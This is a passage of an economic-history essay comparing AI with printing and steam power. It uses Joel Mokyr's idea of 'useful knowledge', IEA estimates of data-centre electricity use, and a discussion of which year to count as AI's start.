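The best argument for a real sequence comes from Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. He credits modern growth to what he calls "useful knowledge". According to the Nobel Prize's popular summary (2025), this consists of propositional knowledge, which explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, such as practical instructions. A law about the pressure of gases is propositional knowledge, and a recipe for smelting iron is prescriptive.

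In *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2007) argues that before 1750 people knew many techniques that worked but seldom knew why they worked. They had "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Inventors could find good devices by trial and error but could not easily improve them, because they did not know which changes were hopeless. One of his fifteenth-century examples is the printing press, which soon settled into a standard design and then hardly improved. He thinks cotton machinery and early steam engines could have stalled in the same way.

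What prevented this, in his view, was a fall in the cost of getting at knowledge that somebody else already had. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, divides this access cost into four parts:

- finding out that anyone has the knowledge at all
- finding who can supply it most cheaply
- acquiring it, for instance by reading an article or hiring an expert
- checking how far the experts agree and how sure they are

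Printed books and journals lowered all four, as did better roads and post, standard measures and clearer technical drawings. James Neilson's hot blast of 1828 is a good example. Neilson had learned of the chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac's calculation of how much gases expand when heated. He used that and his own experiments to persuade Scottish ironmasters to heat the air they blew into their furnaces, which saved a great deal of fuel.

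To explain the Industrial Revolution, Mokyr puts more weight on the Enlightenment belief that knowledge should solve practical problems than on printing. He writes that "in and of itself printing was not decisive", since otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. Part of his evidence is that almost all the countries that were rich and industrial by 1914 had been through the Enlightenment, though he accepts that this doesn't prove a cause. He also accepts that most of the first inventions of the Industrial Revolution owed little directly to science. His account is therefore better at explaining why growth continued than why it began, and Allen's argument about wages and cheap coal may help explain the beginning.

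The steam engine shows how hard it is to divide credit between print and fossil energy. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), traces the engine back to Evangelista Torricelli, who discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, and Denis Papin built model steam engines. Newcomen's engine of 1712 used atmospheric pressure to drive its piston. These advances would probably have come more slowly without books and letters, and few people would have wanted the engine without coal. An estimate of what Europe would have lost without print therefore overlaps with a similar estimate for steam. Adding the two would count part of the gain twice, as happened with fuel and engines in the Swedish simulation.

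AI depends on both print and fossil energy. Developers train language models on text, much of it written for print, and run them on electricity. Mokyr's list of access costs also helps show what AI adds. An engineer can learn from a chatbot within seconds that a useful result exists, who found it and roughly what it is. The chatbot helps less with the last item on the list, except in mathematics, because its sources are hard to trace.

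In the same lecture, Mokyr asked whether AI is "the mother of all GPT's" (general-purpose technologies) and called it a "fabulous" research assistant. He noted that ChatGPT wrote the passage he displayed praising AI in that role. He reasons that new instruments, such as the telescope and X-ray crystallography, have repeatedly led to waves of discovery. This is a reason to expect AI to help science, but it does not show how much.

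### AI's use of electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. AI's share is smaller, because data centres also handle email, video and company records.

That share is rising. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data centres' electricity use in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours. Their use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, so they accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the growth in the world's electricity use that year. Data centres built mainly for AI used 50 per cent more. In April 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a slightly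 higher figure in November, roughly 1,000.

AI's total energy use is growing even though each task needs far less energy than before. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. But an agent's task or a generated video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer, and the number of users is growing. Something similar happened with steam power in Britain, where total coal use rose as engines became more efficient.

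Data centres still use little energy compared with what the world gets from fossil fuels. The electricity that all data centres used in 2025 contained as much energy as about 42 million tonnes of oil, while the world burned about 4,800 million tonnes of oil that year. Generating that electricity takes more fuel than this, but even three times as much would be less than 3 per cent of the oil burned. Investment is much larger by comparison. Five technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA notes that their investment now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

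IEA head Fatih Birol points out in the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that there is no AI without energy. This is true even though AI accounts for a small share of demand, just as oil was indispensable while it made up a small share of spending. Some of the energy for AI will come from fossil fuel. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired generators on data centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States, because developers there face long waits for a grid connection.

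AI may also change how much energy everyone else uses. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent by 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3 per cent of the energy consumers use, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. These effects might roughly cancel out. The estimates give no reason to think that intelligence will soon replace energy as what people most need to harness. People will need more electricity as they use more AI, much as they kept burning coal after they turned to oil.

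### How old AI is

Comparing AI's progress with steam's requires a starting date for each. People date AI from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field; from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin; or from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each date is comparable to a different point in the history of steam.

| Start for AI | Similar event for steam | AI's age in 2026 | Steam at that age |
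|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: research begins under the name AI | 1690: Papin's first model with a piston | 70 years | 1760: 6% of British power from steam, water and wind |
| 2012: the method clearly beats its rivals | 1712: Newcomen's working engine | 14 years | 1726: pumps at some mines |
| 2022: a product anyone can use | 1776: Watt's first engines in commercial use | 4 years | 1780: a few dozen Watt engines |

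AI has spread much faster than steam did if we count from 2012 or 2022. The two look more alike if we count from 1956, since AI was then in use for 5.7 per cent of American working hours at about the same age as steam was when it supplied 6 per cent of mechanical power.

Most historians would date the start of steam power to Watt's patent of 1769. By 1800, 31 years later, Britain had about one steam horsepower for every 300 people, and von Tunzelmann estimates that national income would have been about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, American workers reported that AI was saving them 1.6 per cent of their working hours. If a tenth of that saving became extra output, AI's proportional effect on the American economy in 2025 had already matched that of Watt's engine on Britain's in 1800.

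The result changes if we date AI from 1956. By 1839, 70 years after Watt's patent, railways were spreading and, on Crafts's figures, steam had added almost 3 per cent to output per worker since 1760. AI would be behind steam at the same age unless its older uses, which we would then have to count, are worth more than another 1 per cent. These include spam filters, machine translation and the ranking of search results.

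The starting date also affects when AI would peak if it followed steam's path. Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. On the same schedule, AI's would peak between 2036 and 2056 if AI began in 1956, and after 2100 if it began in 2022. Counting from 1956 therefore puts AI close to its largest effects but makes its progress so far look slow. Its progress looks fast when counted from 2022, but then most of the wait is still ahead. People who point to how quickly ChatGPT spread and also expect an early peak on steam's schedule are inconsistently using both starting dates.

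For most purposes, 2012 is the fairest starting date for AI. Today's systems are larger and much-improved versions of the neural networks that succeeded then, just as later steam engines were improved versions of Newcomen's and Watt's. Much of the research after 1956, by contrast, used methods that developers have since largely abandoned. Starting from 2022 is reasonable for measuring how fast the public adopted a finished product, but it exaggerates the speed of the technology as a whole because it leaves out the decade of work that made the product possible.

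### What AI shares with the earlier cases and what may be new

All four technologies had little effect until other things were in place, such as merchants' manuals for printing, better boilers for steam, and roads and filling stations for cars. Programmers who use AI still can't review and release code as fast as they write it. The gains were also uneven. Ports did better than inland cities, handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, and AI seems so far to have hurt young workers most.

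Makrehchi describes another pattern in the computing revolutions of the past fifty years, in which use spreads widely but production stays concentrated. AI fits this pattern because a billion people use chatbots, but only a few companies can train the largest models. Oil fits it too, since anyone could buy petrol but a few countries held most of the reserves. Early printing does not, because any craftsman who could cast type could set up a press.

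AI has spread faster than printing or steam power did, partly because it could use older technologies that were already in place. The printers who followed Gutenberg had to carry their equipment from town to town, and buyers of Watt's steam engines had to build engine houses, while OpenAI could reach people through the phones they already owned.

Machines have replaced some mental work before, as mechanical calculators did with sums, but the range of mental work AI can do may be new. AI can draft a contract, repair a program and look for a proof, none of which a calculator, press or engine could do. If that range keeps growing, displaced workers will have fewer other tasks to move to.

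The most important difference, if it lasts, is that AI already does part of the research that produces its successors, whereas steam engines did not design better steam engines. But one company's doubled pace is too little evidence to tell whether progress will keep accelerating.

Mokyr worries that institutions will not keep up with AI. He says they usually adapted to new technology in the past, but slowly, and he compares a sudden change to the shocks that cause mass extinctions. Under a test Makrehchi proposes, AI is following the usual pattern if labour markets, schools and courts adjust within years, but not if change overwhelms them within months. Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell over nearly three years, which is closer to the usual pattern. Even that is fast compared with the Industrial Revolution, when handloom weavers' pay took 25 years to fall from its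 peak to its starting level.
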